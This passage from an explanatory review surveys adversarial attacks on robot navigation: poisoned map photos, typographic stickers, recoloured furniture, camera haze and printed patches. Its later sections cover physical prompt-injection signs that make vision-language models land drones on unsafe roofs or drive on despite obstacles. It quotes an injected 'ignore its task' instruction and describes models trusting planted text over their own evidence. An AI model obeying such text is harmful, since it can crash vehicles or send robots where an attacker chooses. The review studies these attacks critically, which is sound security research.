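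Ten routes per map also leave a lot of uncertainty. For 9 successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from 55% to almost 100%. For 3 out of 10, it runs from 7% to 65%. A result of 10 out of 10 fits a true rate as low as 69%. The difference between the maps is probably real, because if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. But these calculations assume that the routes are independent, and they would be less independent if they shared a target.

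### From a planned route to a moving robot

Islam and colleagues computed the routes on recorded maps and don't report driving a real robot, although they write about what "the robot" did. Shah and colleagues' outdoor tests suggest that a robot would follow a bad plan quite reliably. Their robot needed human intervention about once every 6.4 km, and they traced all the unsuccessful runs to planning rather than driving.

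LM-Nav also uses the stored photos for driving, which could hinder the attack. ViNG steers the robot to the next place on the route by comparing the live camera image with the photo stored for that place. The changes are faint and designed for CLIP, so ViNG would probably still recognize the place. If it didn't, the robot might get lost instead of following the attacker's route.

Other robots work out where they are by using stored photos, a task called visual place recognition. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) tested attacks on several leading methods. Random noise generally did little harm, but the methods were vulnerable to attacks that exploited similarities between places. An attack on image matching can therefore give a robot the wrong location for itself as well as the wrong destination.

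Each altered map was also made for one instruction from one starting place, and Islam and colleagues don't report what happened to other instructions on the same map. Effects on other instructions could shorten the time an attack goes unnoticed. If an altered photo outscores every real stop sign, it may also divert robots that the attacker isn't targeting, and someone would probably investigate. A robot that repeats the same few errands would be an easier target than one that gets a new instruction every time.

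### Why not just edit the map?

Someone who can change the map's image files could perhaps also delete a connection, change coordinates or swap the photos of two places. None of these requires CLIP or any optimization, so why would an attacker make invisible changes instead?

Islam and colleagues say that nobody can spot the changes to the photos by eye. A person checking the map would see the right photos in the right places, with all the connections intact, whereas swapped photos might look wrong to anyone who knows the site. This advantage is real but limited. Islam and colleagues didn't ask people to look for the changes, and even an invisible change only escapes notice if the person looks at the photo by itself. If the planner displayed each photo beside the landmark it had been matched to, the operator would see a picture of a lawn labeled "fire hydrant".

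Software can also detect an altered image from its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one pixel does. An operator who stores the original checksums safely would discover an altered photo as easily as a deleted connection. Islam and colleagues instead propose a detector that adds a little noise to each image. This detector would be more useful when there is no trusted original to compare with.

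The objection is therefore right about an intruder who can edit the whole map, who has simpler options and gains little from disguising the change if the operator checks the files. It is weaker against someone who can only supply photos. Shah and colleagues point out that map data could come from earlier drives or from robots exploring on their own, so a company might well combine images from many robots or buy them from a supplier. The altered photos would then be in the map from the start, and checking the files against their original checksums wouldn't reveal them. But LM-Nav would also use those photos to work out the map's connections, and Islam and colleagues didn't test this because they altered finished maps.

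Access of either kind is plausible. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists maps and logs among the long-term knowledge an attacker could poison. It also cites studies that found risks from message tampering and weak authorization in the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that passes messages between a robot's components. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls the stored memory of embodied AI systems a "durable attack surface" because a false entry can keep causing unsafe behaviour long after the attacker has left. Neither survey gives an example of anyone altering a working robot's map photos.

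### Changing a map through the robot's camera

No independent group appears to have repeated the LM-Nav experiment as of October 2026. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), a later paper by Islam, Liu and others, cites the experiment but covers the image encoders, not the routes. The success rates therefore come from one group, one navigation system and 20 routes.

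The closest extension is *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), which studies a simulated household robot that updates its map as it moves. The robot has to find a requested object, pick it up and carry it to another place. It uses CLIP to compare everything it detects with the object's name. If the best match has a cosine similarity above 0.28, the robot labels it as the requested object in a 3D map of the home and doesn't check the label again.

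The attacker prints the object's name on a sticker and leaves it somewhere the robot will pass before it finds the real object. The attacker needs brief access to the home but not to the robot's software, because the robot itself adds the false entry to its map.

Iranmanesh and Liu counted an attack as successful if the robot picked up anything other than the requested object, which happened in 40 of 59 runs (68%). In 37 of the 40, the robot took the sticker itself, so the attacker controlled where it went in 63% of all runs. In the other three, it took a knife in front of the sticker. In several runs, the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then came back for it because of the label in the map. Removing the sticker after the robot had seen it would not have corrected the map.

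The sticker's score also looks normal, because stickers and real target objects both scored between 0.28 and 0.30. A rule that rejected suspiciously good matches could catch a map photo with a similarity of 0.75, but it would miss the sticker. Raising the threshold above 0.30 would stop the robot from finding real target objects.

The success rate applies to a system that Iranmanesh and Liu had modified to be vulnerable. The original robot software, HomeRobot, identified objects with a detector that doesn't respond to printed words, so they added CLIP to represent other systems that rely on it. Without any attack, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks and failed at the final step, putting the object down, in another 49. They tested the attack on only those 59 tasks, because an attack can't be shown to have sent the robot to the wrong object if the robot wouldn't have found the right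 one anyway.

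## Can altered objects or camera images steer an agent?

The sticker that misled the household robot worked because CLIP responds to printed words. An attacker can also change the colours of an ordinary object, such as a sofa, or add a pattern to the robot's camera images. In a simulator, recoloured furniture sent one navigation agent to a destination the attacker chose in about a fifth of cases. Patterns added to camera images made agents fail more often than that, but those experiments measured only failure, not whether an attacker could choose the destination.

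The first attacks of both kinds had narrower goals. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) altered objects to mislead agents that explore a simulated home and answer questions about it. Yang and colleagues point out that the attack targeted the agents' answers instead of their path, and that the scenes were synthetic. *Consistent Attack* (2023) added the same noise pattern to every camera image along an agent's route. Li and colleagues describe it as effective against agents trained by trial and error, but add that most attacks on camera images have required access to the model's gradients.

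### Recolouring a sofa to change a route

Yang and colleagues start from a 3D model of a real building, whose surface colours are stored in an image called a texture. They pick a viewpoint near a large object and a path that the agent should take from there. The attack changes only the object's colours, so a sofa, for example, keeps its shape and position.

A program called a renderer draws the panorama that the agent would see from the chosen viewpoint. From this panorama, the instruction and the earlier steps, HAMT gives a probability for each possible action. The loss is high if HAMT considers the attacker's path unlikely:

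L = −Σ ln P(next action on the attacker's path | instruction, actions so far, panoramas so far)

Suppose the object stands at viewpoint B in the corridor from the scoring example, and the attacker wants the agent to enter the side room at X, continue to Y and stop. If HAMT gives these three actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the whole path has a probability of 0.04 and the loss is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2. If new colours raise the probabilities to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, the loss falls to about 1.4. HAMT always takes the most probable action, so the agent follows the whole path only if each of the three actions is the most probable at its step.

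To find such colours, the attacker must know how each one affects the loss. The renderer is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in the texture would change each pixel of the panorama. HAMT's gradients show how each pixel affects the probabilities. Combining the two gives a gradient for the texture. The attacker then adjusts the colours step by step, as in embedding matching, except that the target is a series of actions rather than an embedding.

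The agent sees the object from several places as it moves, and a pattern that works from one may not work from the next. Yang and colleagues therefore rendered the object from the chosen viewpoint and the next two on the attacker's path, using the same texture each time. Across 147 cases, the agent ended at the attacker's destination 19% of the time when they used all three views and 4% when they used only the first.

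### Instructions and arrival routes the attacker can't predict

Someone who recolours a sofa in a hotel lobby doesn't know what instruction the next robot will have or which door it will come through. HAMT's choices depend on both, so colours computed for a single run might exploit some peculiarity of that run and have no effect on the next robot.

Yang and colleagues therefore optimized each texture on several runs that passed the same viewpoint. They then tested it on a different instruction, with a route to that viewpoint that they had not used in the optimization. They had 273 test cases from R2R, with 68 objects in 39 buildings, and 254 from RxR, with 20 objects in 9 buildings. Each case had its own texture, which took an average of 40 minutes to compute for R2R and 90 minutes for RxR on one graphics processor.

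In each test, they moved HAMT along the correct route to the altered object and then let it choose its own actions. The rates below therefore apply only to agents that reach the object. The attack would not affect a robot that takes a wrong turn earlier or has no reason to pass the sofa.

HAMT was tested on new instructions, but only in buildings where it had trained. Navigation agents usually do worse in new buildings, as HAMT's predecessors did on R2R. An agent that predicts its route less confidently might be easier to divert, but it might also respond less predictably to a texture. The experiment doesn't show which would happen in a new building.

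Drawn images are also less detailed than the photos HAMT trained on. Even without an attack, they reduced its success rate from 76% to 70% on R2R and from 59% to 53% on RxR. The attack's effect is therefore the difference between results on drawn images with the altered object and results on drawn images with the original one.

### Stopping an agent is easier than leading it away

The first row of the table comes from textures made only to trigger the stop action. The other rows come from textures made to lead the agent along a path to a destination at least 3 m from the user's goal.

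| What the agent did | R2R, original object | R2R, altered object | RxR, original object | RxR, altered object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped on reaching the object | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
| Stopped at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Reached the attacker's destination at any point | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Completed the user's instruction | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

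The R2R stopping rates seem to cover only 204 of the 273 cases, because Yang and colleagues left out runs that should have ended at the object anyway. They suggest that such textures could create no-go zones for robots. An attacker would have some control over where the robot stops, but could only choose spots already on its route.

An attacker has to control only one decision to make an agent stop, but several in a row to lead it to a new destination. If each decision independently went the attacker's way 76% of the time, three moves and a stop would all succeed about 33% of the time (0.76⁴). Real decisions aren't independent, and the later ones are harder to control because the altered object gets smaller or disappears from view as the agent moves away from it.

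The fall from 82% to 54% in R2R success includes both disruption and redirection. With the altered object, the agent completed the user's instruction in 147 of the 273 cases and stopped at the attacker's destination in 59. It did neither in at least 67 cases, compared with at least 38 when the object was unaltered. These are minimums because a run that stops within 3 m of both destinations counts in both totals. The attack reliably caused more failures, but fewer than half of the failed runs ended where the attacker wanted.

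On RxR, the agent did neither in at least 137 of 254 cases. In many of these, it passed through the attacker's destination and kept going, since it reached that destination in 200 cases overall but stopped there in only 52. With no attack, it passed through the same places in 90 cases. Even so, an attacker would succeed much more often at getting the robot to go past a certain spot than at getting it to wait there.

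Yang and colleagues think HAMT had learned how long RxR routes usually are. These average about 10.5 steps, compared with 6.1 for R2R, while the attack required the agent to stop after only four to six. Their explanation fits the runs in which the agent passed the destination and kept going. It fits the unaltered runs less well, because HAMT stopped too early at the object in 14% of RxR cases and only 1% of R2R cases. A model strongly inclined against stopping early should have made this mistake less often on RxR. HAMT generally navigates less well on RxR, so ordinary errors may account for some of these stops.

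### Which objects work, and how much they have to change

Altered objects steered the agent more effectively when they filled more of its view. Yang and colleagues measured how closely the agent's path matched the attacker's, using nDTW on a scale from 0 to 100. On R2R, the average score rose from 31 with the original object to 47 with the altered one. The attack's score was 0.59 points higher for each extra percentage point of the view that the object filled at the chosen viewpoint. If the trend is linear, an attack using an object that filled 40% of the view would score about 12 points more than one using an object that filled 20%. The increase was 1.50 points per percentage point when they averaged the object's size over the whole path, so it helps if the object stays in sight.

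The study considered only large objects, which had to fill at least 40% of one of the 36 views in the panorama. Sofas and tables were the easiest types to exploit, probably because of their size. The results provide little evidence about smaller objects, such as mugs or picture frames.

Whether the instruction mentioned the object made no detectable difference. The attack on LM-Nav, by contrast, works by making a photo match a landmark's name. If HAMT were mistaking the sofa for a landmark, the wording of the instruction might matter more. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such agents link words to objects only weakly. The new colours may act on HAMT more directly, by making a direction look like one to take regardless of the instruction.

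The changes were large, with each colour value moving by up to 30% of the full range, or about 77 levels out of 255. In the map photos that Islam and colleagues altered, the typical change was about two levels, although a typical change isn't directly comparable with a maximum. A person would probably notice the sofa's odd pattern but might not suspect anything, because furniture comes in all sorts of patterns.

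Tightening the limit weakened the attack only modestly. On the 147 cases used for comparisons, the agent ended at the attacker's destination in 24 cases with a limit of 0.1, 28 with 0.3 and 33 with 0.5. Running the optimization for twice as long, with the limit still at 0.3, raised the number from 28 to 39. The method can therefore achieve more than 21.61%, and an attacker who planned to use one object for months could run the longer optimization.

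The attacker would also need HAMT's weights and an accurate 3D model of the building. Yang and colleagues used the same renderer to make and test each texture, so they knew exactly how the object would look to the agent. On a real sofa, the printed fabric, the lamps and the camera's exposure would alter the colours. The agent would also see the object from places between the fixed viewpoints. Yang and colleagues didn't test the effect of these differences. They think physical versions may be possible, because other researchers have printed adversarial images that still fooled a model and have moved navigation agents from simulators to real robots.

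### Giving an object a false name

Some robots do rely on naming objects correctly. They use a vision-language model to map where objects are, then drive to the part of the map that best matches the user's request. In *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) attacked four such systems (VLMaps, CoW, CLIP-Fields and ORION) by recolouring an object so that the model would label it differently.

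Their method first finds the object in many images of a room and identifies the 3D points that belong to it. It then adjusts the colours of those points to minimize a loss. One part of the loss pulls the embedding of the object's region towards a photo of the target object, such as a table, and another pulls it towards the word "table". A third keeps the embedding of the background unchanged, so that the robot still recognizes the rest of the room. The loss also penalizes large differences in colour and shape from the original object.

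The hard part is finding one set of colours that works from every side. The method gives more weight to views in which the object is large and easy to recognize. If a change that improves one view would undo too much progress on the previous view, the method rejects it and tries a smaller change. No colour value could change by more than 32 levels out of 255, less than half of what Yang and colleagues allowed.

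In one example, the model recognized a chair with a score of 0.44 before the attack and labeled it a table with a score of 0.81 afterward. An older method that adds noise to the whole image only lowered the "chair" score to 0.41. Another, which adds a patch to each image separately, lowered it to 0.13 but didn't work from new angles. Xie and colleagues also adapted the Spatiotemporal attack from 2020. It succeeded when the agent took routes similar to those used to prepare the attack, but did poorly when a different instruction led to a different route. Yang and colleagues tried to solve this same problem by optimizing over several runs.

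An attack like this could in principle redirect a robot to a place the attacker can predict. If the model labels the chair as a table, a robot sent to the table might drive to the chair. The experiments didn't measure whether this happened. An agent succeeded if it stopped within 1 m of the object the user had asked for, and the attack aimed to make it fail. A separate success rate for the attack counted only wrong labels. A robot with a mislabeled chair in its map may go to the chair, to a real table that still scores higher, or to another part of the building.

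When an instruction named several objects to visit, altering the first one also reduced success on the later ones, because the agent had moved to an area where it was less likely to find them. Altering the last object affected only that goal. An attacker seeking the most disruption would therefore alter an object the agent looks for early.

Unlike Yang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker doesn't have access to the robot's model. Switching to a different image encoder within the same family of models reduced the attack's effect by at most 25%. Switching to an agent with a different vision-language model reduced it much more, to about the level that older methods reached with full access to the model. So an attacker could prepare an object using an openly available model, but it would probably work less often.

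Xie and colleagues mention paint and 3D printing as ways to make such an object, but in their experiments they replaced the object's colour and depth data and rebuilt the robot's map from the altered data. They also checked whether the attack survived image changes that might occur in practice, and it mostly did. Brightness changes had little effect, while random noise and slanting the image weakened the attack more. These edits imitate some of what a camera does, but they can't show how well a painter could match the colours.

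### A haze over the camera images

AdvNav, the attack by Li and colleagues, needs no gradients. It adds the same pattern to every camera image the agent receives while following an instruction. The pattern is Perlin noise, smooth patches of light and dark that graphics programmers use to draw things like clouds, and it looks rather like haze or dust on the lens. A few numbers control the whole pattern, so the attack has much less to search through than if it chose each of an image's 150,528 colour values separately.

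In each round, the search adds ten new candidates, one at a time, to the most harmful pattern found so far and runs the whole instruction with each. It keeps the most harmful result, then produces the next ten candidates by combining and slightly altering the most successful ones. After 20 rounds, the agent may have tried the same instruction 200 times. For HAMT, the search took 6.77 rounds on average, at about 32 seconds each, so the average attack took less than four minutes.

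A search like this needs a way to measure progress before the first failure. Suppose HAMT gives the correct action a probability of 0.7 and the most likely wrong action 0.2, and a little haze changes these to 0.50 and 0.45. The agent still takes the correct action, but the gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05, so the search continues in that direction. AdvNav adds up these gaps over the whole run. Once a pattern pushes the agent off the correct route, AdvNav instead compares patterns by how far from the goal the agent stops and how much its SPL falls.

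The attacker therefore needs to know the correct action at each step, as well as the action probabilities and final scores. A developer testing an agent on a benchmark has all of these.

Li and colleagues measured how much this access helps. In tests apparently run on HAMT, patterns found by random search without feedback had an attack success rate of 23.40%. Using only the final result of each run as feedback raised the rate to 30.85%, while using only the action probabilities raised it to 45.74%, almost as high as the full method's 47.87%. Most of AdvNav's advantage over random search thus comes from the action probabilities, which a working robot is unlikely to reveal.

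The table compares AdvNav with three simpler disturbances, each tuned by its own search with the same limit on runs. The attack success rate is the share of instructions that the agent completed with clean images but failed with the disturbance.

| Disturbance | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in brightness | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch over part of the view | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
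| Separate random noise on each pixel | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

The HAMT column covers 2,349 instructions in 11 buildings that were new to the agent. The per-building rates are consistent with a total of 739 failures among the 1,487 instructions that HAMT completed with clean images. The 100% success rate in one building means little because it seems to come from only six instructions. Each MapGPT column comes from a sample of 165 instructions, only some of which the agent completed with clean images.

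HAMT's average distance from the goal rose from 3.94 m to 6.05 m. But the search was not designed to bring the agent to a particular place, so AdvNav is evidence only of disruption. The search could instead reward patterns that bring the agent closer to a chosen destination, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest this would work much less often.

Covering part of the view hurt HAMT much more than changing the brightness did, while the reverse was true for MapGPT. A developer who tested MapGPT only with black patches would conclude that it was fairly robust and miss that a disturbance across the whole image could make it fail more than half the time.

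### Would the language-model agents have failed anyway?

HAMT gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so if it completes an instruction with clean images and fails with haze, the haze caused the failure. An agent such as MapGPT can take a different route on a second attempt even if nothing has changed, because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

This matters because AdvNav makes many attempts. If an agent completes a certain instruction 99% of the time and haze has no effect on it, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% in ten runs and 87% in 200 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A search that stopped at the first failure and counted it as a successful attack would make a harmless haze pattern look highly effective. The search on HAMT averaged 6.77 rounds out of a possible 20, which suggests that it did stop early.

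Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs of MapGPT with clean images, so they don't directly control for variation between runs. They also don't report rerunning the agent with the final pattern, which would show whether it failed consistently.

The paper's black-patch results put a rough limit on how many failures could be random, though. The patch was allowed as many runs as AdvNav, so it had a similar chance to benefit from random failures. It caused failures on 17.78% of instructions with Qwen3-VL and 27.40% with GPT-4V. If both searches used their runs in similar ways, random failures can't explain much more than that, and most of AdvNav's failure rates of 65.96% and 87.30% must come from the haze. This reasoning is weaker if the search for the best patch position used fewer runs or stopped under different conditions.

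The percentages are some evidence that clean runs varied. Each one should be the number of failures divided by the number of instructions that MapGPT completed with clean images, and that divisor should be the same for all four disturbances. With Qwen3-VL, no single divisor fits all four percentages. The brightness result, for example, matches 52 failures out of 107, but no whole number of failures out of 107 gives AdvNav's 65.96%. This could be because each disturbance had its own clean run or its own sample of instructions, or because the percentages are averages of the rates for each building.

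A simple control would be to run MapGPT 200 times on each instruction with clean images and count how many instructions it fails at least once. The experimenters could then run it, say, 20 times with the final haze pattern and compare the failure rate with that of the clean runs. Until someone runs these tests, the HAMT result is more reliable, even though it is lower.

### From simulated objects to printed ones

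Yang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all ran their attacks in simulators. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) comes closer to something an attacker could make. According to Li and colleagues, the attack puts patches on objects in the scene and optimizes their pattern and transparency to mislead agents searching for a named kind of object.

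In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a physical attack on a robot arm. They placed a printed patch 18 cm wide in view of the camera above the arm, which was controlled by OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. To design the patch, the researchers used information from inside the model but only the early part of a task's recorded images. Over 50 trials per task in each condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between two bowls.

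So a computed pattern can still disrupt a robot after it is printed. It is less clear how much of the drop came from the pattern, because the comparison trials apparently had no patch. An ordinary poster of the same size might also have confused the arm to some extent. The experiment tested only whether the arm failed, not whether the patch could make it perform an action the attacker chose.

The arm was also an easier target than a moving robot would be, because its camera stayed in place and the patch faced it throughout the task. A navigating robot would see the patch from changing distances and angles, perhaps for only a few seconds. With a 60-degree field of view, an 18 cm patch fills about 2% of a square image from 1 m away and less than 0.3% from 3 m. The objects in Yang and colleagues' experiment had to fill 40% of the view from their viewpoints. To match that from 2 m away in a real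 building, an attacker would need a square poster almost 1.5 m wide. Smaller patches might still work, particularly on agents that drive close to walls and furniture.

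## Can written words redirect a robot?

In physical prompt injection, someone places text in a scene, and a vision-language model reads it and treats it as an instruction or as trusted information. An attacker has to compute a patch or a texture in advance, but a sign only needs words that the robot's model can read. In one simulation, a sign made a drone land on the attacker's chosen roof in 92% of runs. However, most of the experiments measure a model's answers to single images, and few track where a robot ends up.

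### Why a model may trust a sign

CLIP's tendency to confuse a printed word with the object it names misled the household robot, and many other models share this tendency. Iranmanesh and Liu cite SCAM, a test of 99 vision-language models in which handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

Models that answer in text can also fail by giving too much authority to a sign they have read correctly. This differs from an invisible perturbation, which makes the model detect something that isn't there. An image encoder turns the camera image into embeddings, which a language model processes together with embeddings of the user's prompt. The language model can often read a sign accurately, but this design has no separate step that checks who wrote the words or whether the robot's owner would want the robot to follow them.

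Ignoring all text would make robots less useful, since signs are there to direct people. *SignNav* (2026) describes a navigation system that treats signs as instructions built into the environment, so the robot can find its way without step-by-step directions from a person. A robot also needs to notice when a lift is out of order. It therefore has to judge which signs to trust, and *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls failures of this judgement "trust boundary confusion".

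A sign can mislead a model with an order, such as "turn left", or a false claim, such as "this roof is safe". A model that has learned to refuse orders from strangers might still treat a false claim as true.

### Finding a sign that works from many viewpoints

A sign with a written command often fails to redirect a robot. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) show a driving system, DriveLM running on GPT-4o, correctly stopping for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed. When they changed the sign's colours but kept the word, the system chose to drive on. This single comparison is weak evidence, because GPT-4o can give different answers to the same image, but it led them to search systematically for effective signs.

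Their attack needs no access to the model's weights. The attacker has photos of the scene, knows the robot's task and the standing instructions its model receives, and can send the model test images. A language model proposes short phrases, the attacker tests each one by pasting it into the photos, and the language model uses the results to propose better phrases. A second search then chooses a phrase from this list, along with the colours of the letters and, in some tasks, the background. It tries many combinations and concentrates on the kinds that work best, scoring each combination by the number of photos for which the robot's model gives the answer the attacker wants. Because one sign has to work on all the photos, it should also work from viewpoints the attacker didn't anticipate. Yang and colleagues used the same idea when they optimized a sofa's colours over several views.

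Burbano and colleagues tested their signs on three tasks. A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, a tracking system had to find a particular police car, and DriveLM had to choose a driving action. They compared their signs with those from *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which uses a model to plan the text and its position for each image in a single attempt. The table shows how often the robot's model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

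| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.25% | 72.75% | 71.38% |
| Landing, InternVL2.5 8B | 15.50% | 26.50% | 66.43% | 52.22% |
| Police car, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.00% | 92.00% | 91.00% |
| Police car, InternVL2.5 8B | 14.50% | 42.50% | 92.50% | 66.50% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.22% | 55.67% | 81.78% | 81.92% |
| Driving, InternVL2.5 8B | 29.41% | 47.67% | 54.74% | 51.25% |

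The "no sign" column matters most for InternVL, which gave the attacker's answer on 29% of the driving images even without a sign, so the attack raised that rate by only about 25 percentage points.

The signs worked about as well on new images as on the original ones against GPT-4o, but usually less well against InternVL. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reads text better, so it can still read a sign that isn't ideal for the image. If they are right, better reading makes a model easier to attack. Optimizing signs over many photos also helped them work on new ones. Landing signs made for a single photo worked 84% of the time on that photo but only 48% on new ones.

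The wording generally had more effect than the colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, attacks with optimized colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 25.5% for attacks using phrases from the attacker's list in plain colours. Optimizing both raised the rate to 72.75%. Some of that increase may come from picking the best phrase, since the plain-colour test seems to have used every phrase on the list.

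Burbano and colleagues also tested a computed patch without words on the landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the rate of wrong choices from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. They ran this test on a different model, LLaVA-1.6, so the results can't be fairly compared with those for signs. They suggest, however, that a patch small enough to be practical may have little effect on a model that reasons through a whole scene before it answers.

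### A drone sent to the wrong roof

Burbano and colleagues came closest to measuring redirection in a test in AirSim, a drone simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on a clear roof rather than the debris-covered one next to it. When they put a sign on the debris-covered roof saying that it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though the drone's height, the camera angle and the lighting varied.

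The model's explanation shows that a false claim was enough to influence its choice of roof, without any command from the attacker. The explanation described the left roof as clearly marked safe for landing. It also described the right roof as apparently empty, but counted the lack of a sign against it.

This is redirection, since the attacker chose the roof. It is also an easy case, because there were only two roofs and any wrong landing was on the attacker's choice. The agent that Yang and colleagues attacked could end up in many other places, which helps explain their much lower success rate. Burbano and colleagues don't say how many runs the 92% covers. Their drone also made only one choice, at the end of a flight, instead of following a route with several turns.

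### A real camera, but no complete drives

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and tested them with a small robotic vehicle. They placed a second vehicle directly in front of it, so the correct decision was to stop. The sign was either on the second vehicle or beside it, and an attack succeeded if the model chose to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
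| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

These figures are shares of photographs, not drives. Burbano and colleagues took photos with the vehicle's camera while varying the lighting and the positions of the sign and the vehicle ahead, then recorded the model's decision for each photo. They describe the attack as causing a collision, but their results don't include a count of collisions.

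How often a real drive would end in a crash depends on how the vehicle uses the decisions. Suppose it makes five decisions on its way to the obstacle, each with an independent 42.14% chance of being "proceed". If one wrong decision is enough to cause a crash, the vehicle crashes 94% of the time, but if all five must be wrong, it crashes 1.3% of the time. Even without a sign, InternVL's error rate of 17.40% would produce at least one wrong decision on 62% of drives. Real decisions made moments apart would be far from independent, so these figures show only that the photo results are a poor guide to complete drives.

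The comparison photos had no sign, rather than a blank one or one with harmless text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of an unfamiliar object. For GPT-4o, the effect almost certainly came from the words, because its explanations refer to them. In one case, it identified the vehicle ahead and warned that moving forward could make its own vehicle hit walls or objects. It then told its own vehicle to proceed because the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

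The model noticed the danger and had the evidence it needed to stop, but the sign outweighed that evidence. Although a model's written explanation may not reflect what really determined its answer, the warning and the unsafe decision appear in the same response here. The sign was worded as an order, yet the model treated it in its explanation as information about the road. Similarly, in a DriveLM example, the model turned left through a pedestrian crossing and said it was following the traffic signal and road markings.

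### Distance, angle and the robot's name

*CHAI* optimized its signs for a known task, but someone who leaves a sign in a shopping centre may not know the next robot's task. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed signs for this situation in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. A language model writes many candidate texts that address the robot's model by name and tell it to give a certain response. The attacker pastes them onto pictures of ordinary objects, such as paper bags, and keeps the text that another model reads most accurately. CLIP then helps the attacker pick a spot that is likely to get the robot's attention.

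The name used in written instructions can strongly affect whether a model follows them. In a small demonstration, Ling and colleagues told four models that their name was Nova and asked them to count the traffic lights in an image. Text in the image told the model to ignore its task and answer "No". Two of the four obeyed. When the text was addressed to Bob, none did, and when it was addressed to Nova, all four did. The demonstration used only one image, but it suggests that whom a text addresses may influence models even though they can't verify who wrote it.

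Ling and colleagues tested ten models from around 2024 in simulators and six on a camera-equipped ground vehicle. On the vehicle, the attack's overall success rate was between 80% and 98%, depending on the model. The table shows the success rate at different distances from the text and when the camera saw the text from 60 degrees to one side.

| Model | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | 60° to one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
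| GPT-4o | 93% | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 77% | 21% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 89% | 28% | 31% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 96% | 85% | 31% | 9% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 92% | 76% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 50% | 5% | 3% |

Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to changes in viewpoint, which is true up to about 20 degrees but not at 60. Distance is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a robot often drives towards a sign on its route. At 0.5 m per second, it takes eight seconds to get from 5 m to 1 m away. A system that chooses a new target point every two seconds, as Robostral Navigate does, would make about four decisions in that time, with the text larger each time. A sign along the side of a corridor is harder to use, because the robot sees it at a steeper angle as it approaches.

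Darkness made little difference to the attack, which still worked 55% to 97% of the time at night. Blur from driving over rough ground weakened it more, reducing its success rate against GPT-4o from 93% to 30%.

Signs in other languages might attract less suspicion from people nearby. Burbano and colleagues give examples in which signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English made GPT-4o choose a left turn. Ling and colleagues' measurements suggest that GPT-4o is unusually susceptible to other languages. Its rate was 95% for English and 87% to 88% for Chinese, French and Spanish, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 98% for English to between 19% and 24% for the other three.

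### Repeating a sign is different from obeying it

Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's response contained a target word from the sign, such as "stop", so a model that wrote "there is a sign telling me to stop, but I will continue" would count as compromised. Such miscounts may be rare when the model must choose from a fixed list of driving commands, as it did on the vehicle, but the measure can't rule them out. The measure also doesn't show where the vehicle went. A false "stop" could disrupt a journey, and a false "turn left" could begin a redirection, but getting the vehicle to a destination chosen by the attacker would take further decisions.

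Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, distinguish between a model reading text and following it. They placed objects with text on them, such as a whiteboard, in virtual and real surroundings and asked models to describe the scene. Another model then sorted the answers by whether the tested model repeated the false claim as instructed, gave a description influenced by it, merely reported what the sign said, or showed no effect. Only the first two counted as successes. For example, calling a suburban street a library counted, but describing a street with a sign about a library did not.

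By this stricter measure, the attack succeeded in 57.5% to 66.5% of cases in the virtual scenes, depending on the models and the camera's path. In real rooms and streets, it worked on 52.3% of images for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 55.8% for GPT-4o mini. The real-world test used 216 images, but some were copies of others with changes such as added blur or different brightness, so it covered fewer independent scenes.

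No robot acted on these descriptions. A false description could still affect a system that passes it to a route planner. In Li and Chen's example, an attacker wants a model to describe a staircase as a flat area that is safe to walk on. Whether a robot would then drive down the stairs depends on its other sensors and the planner.

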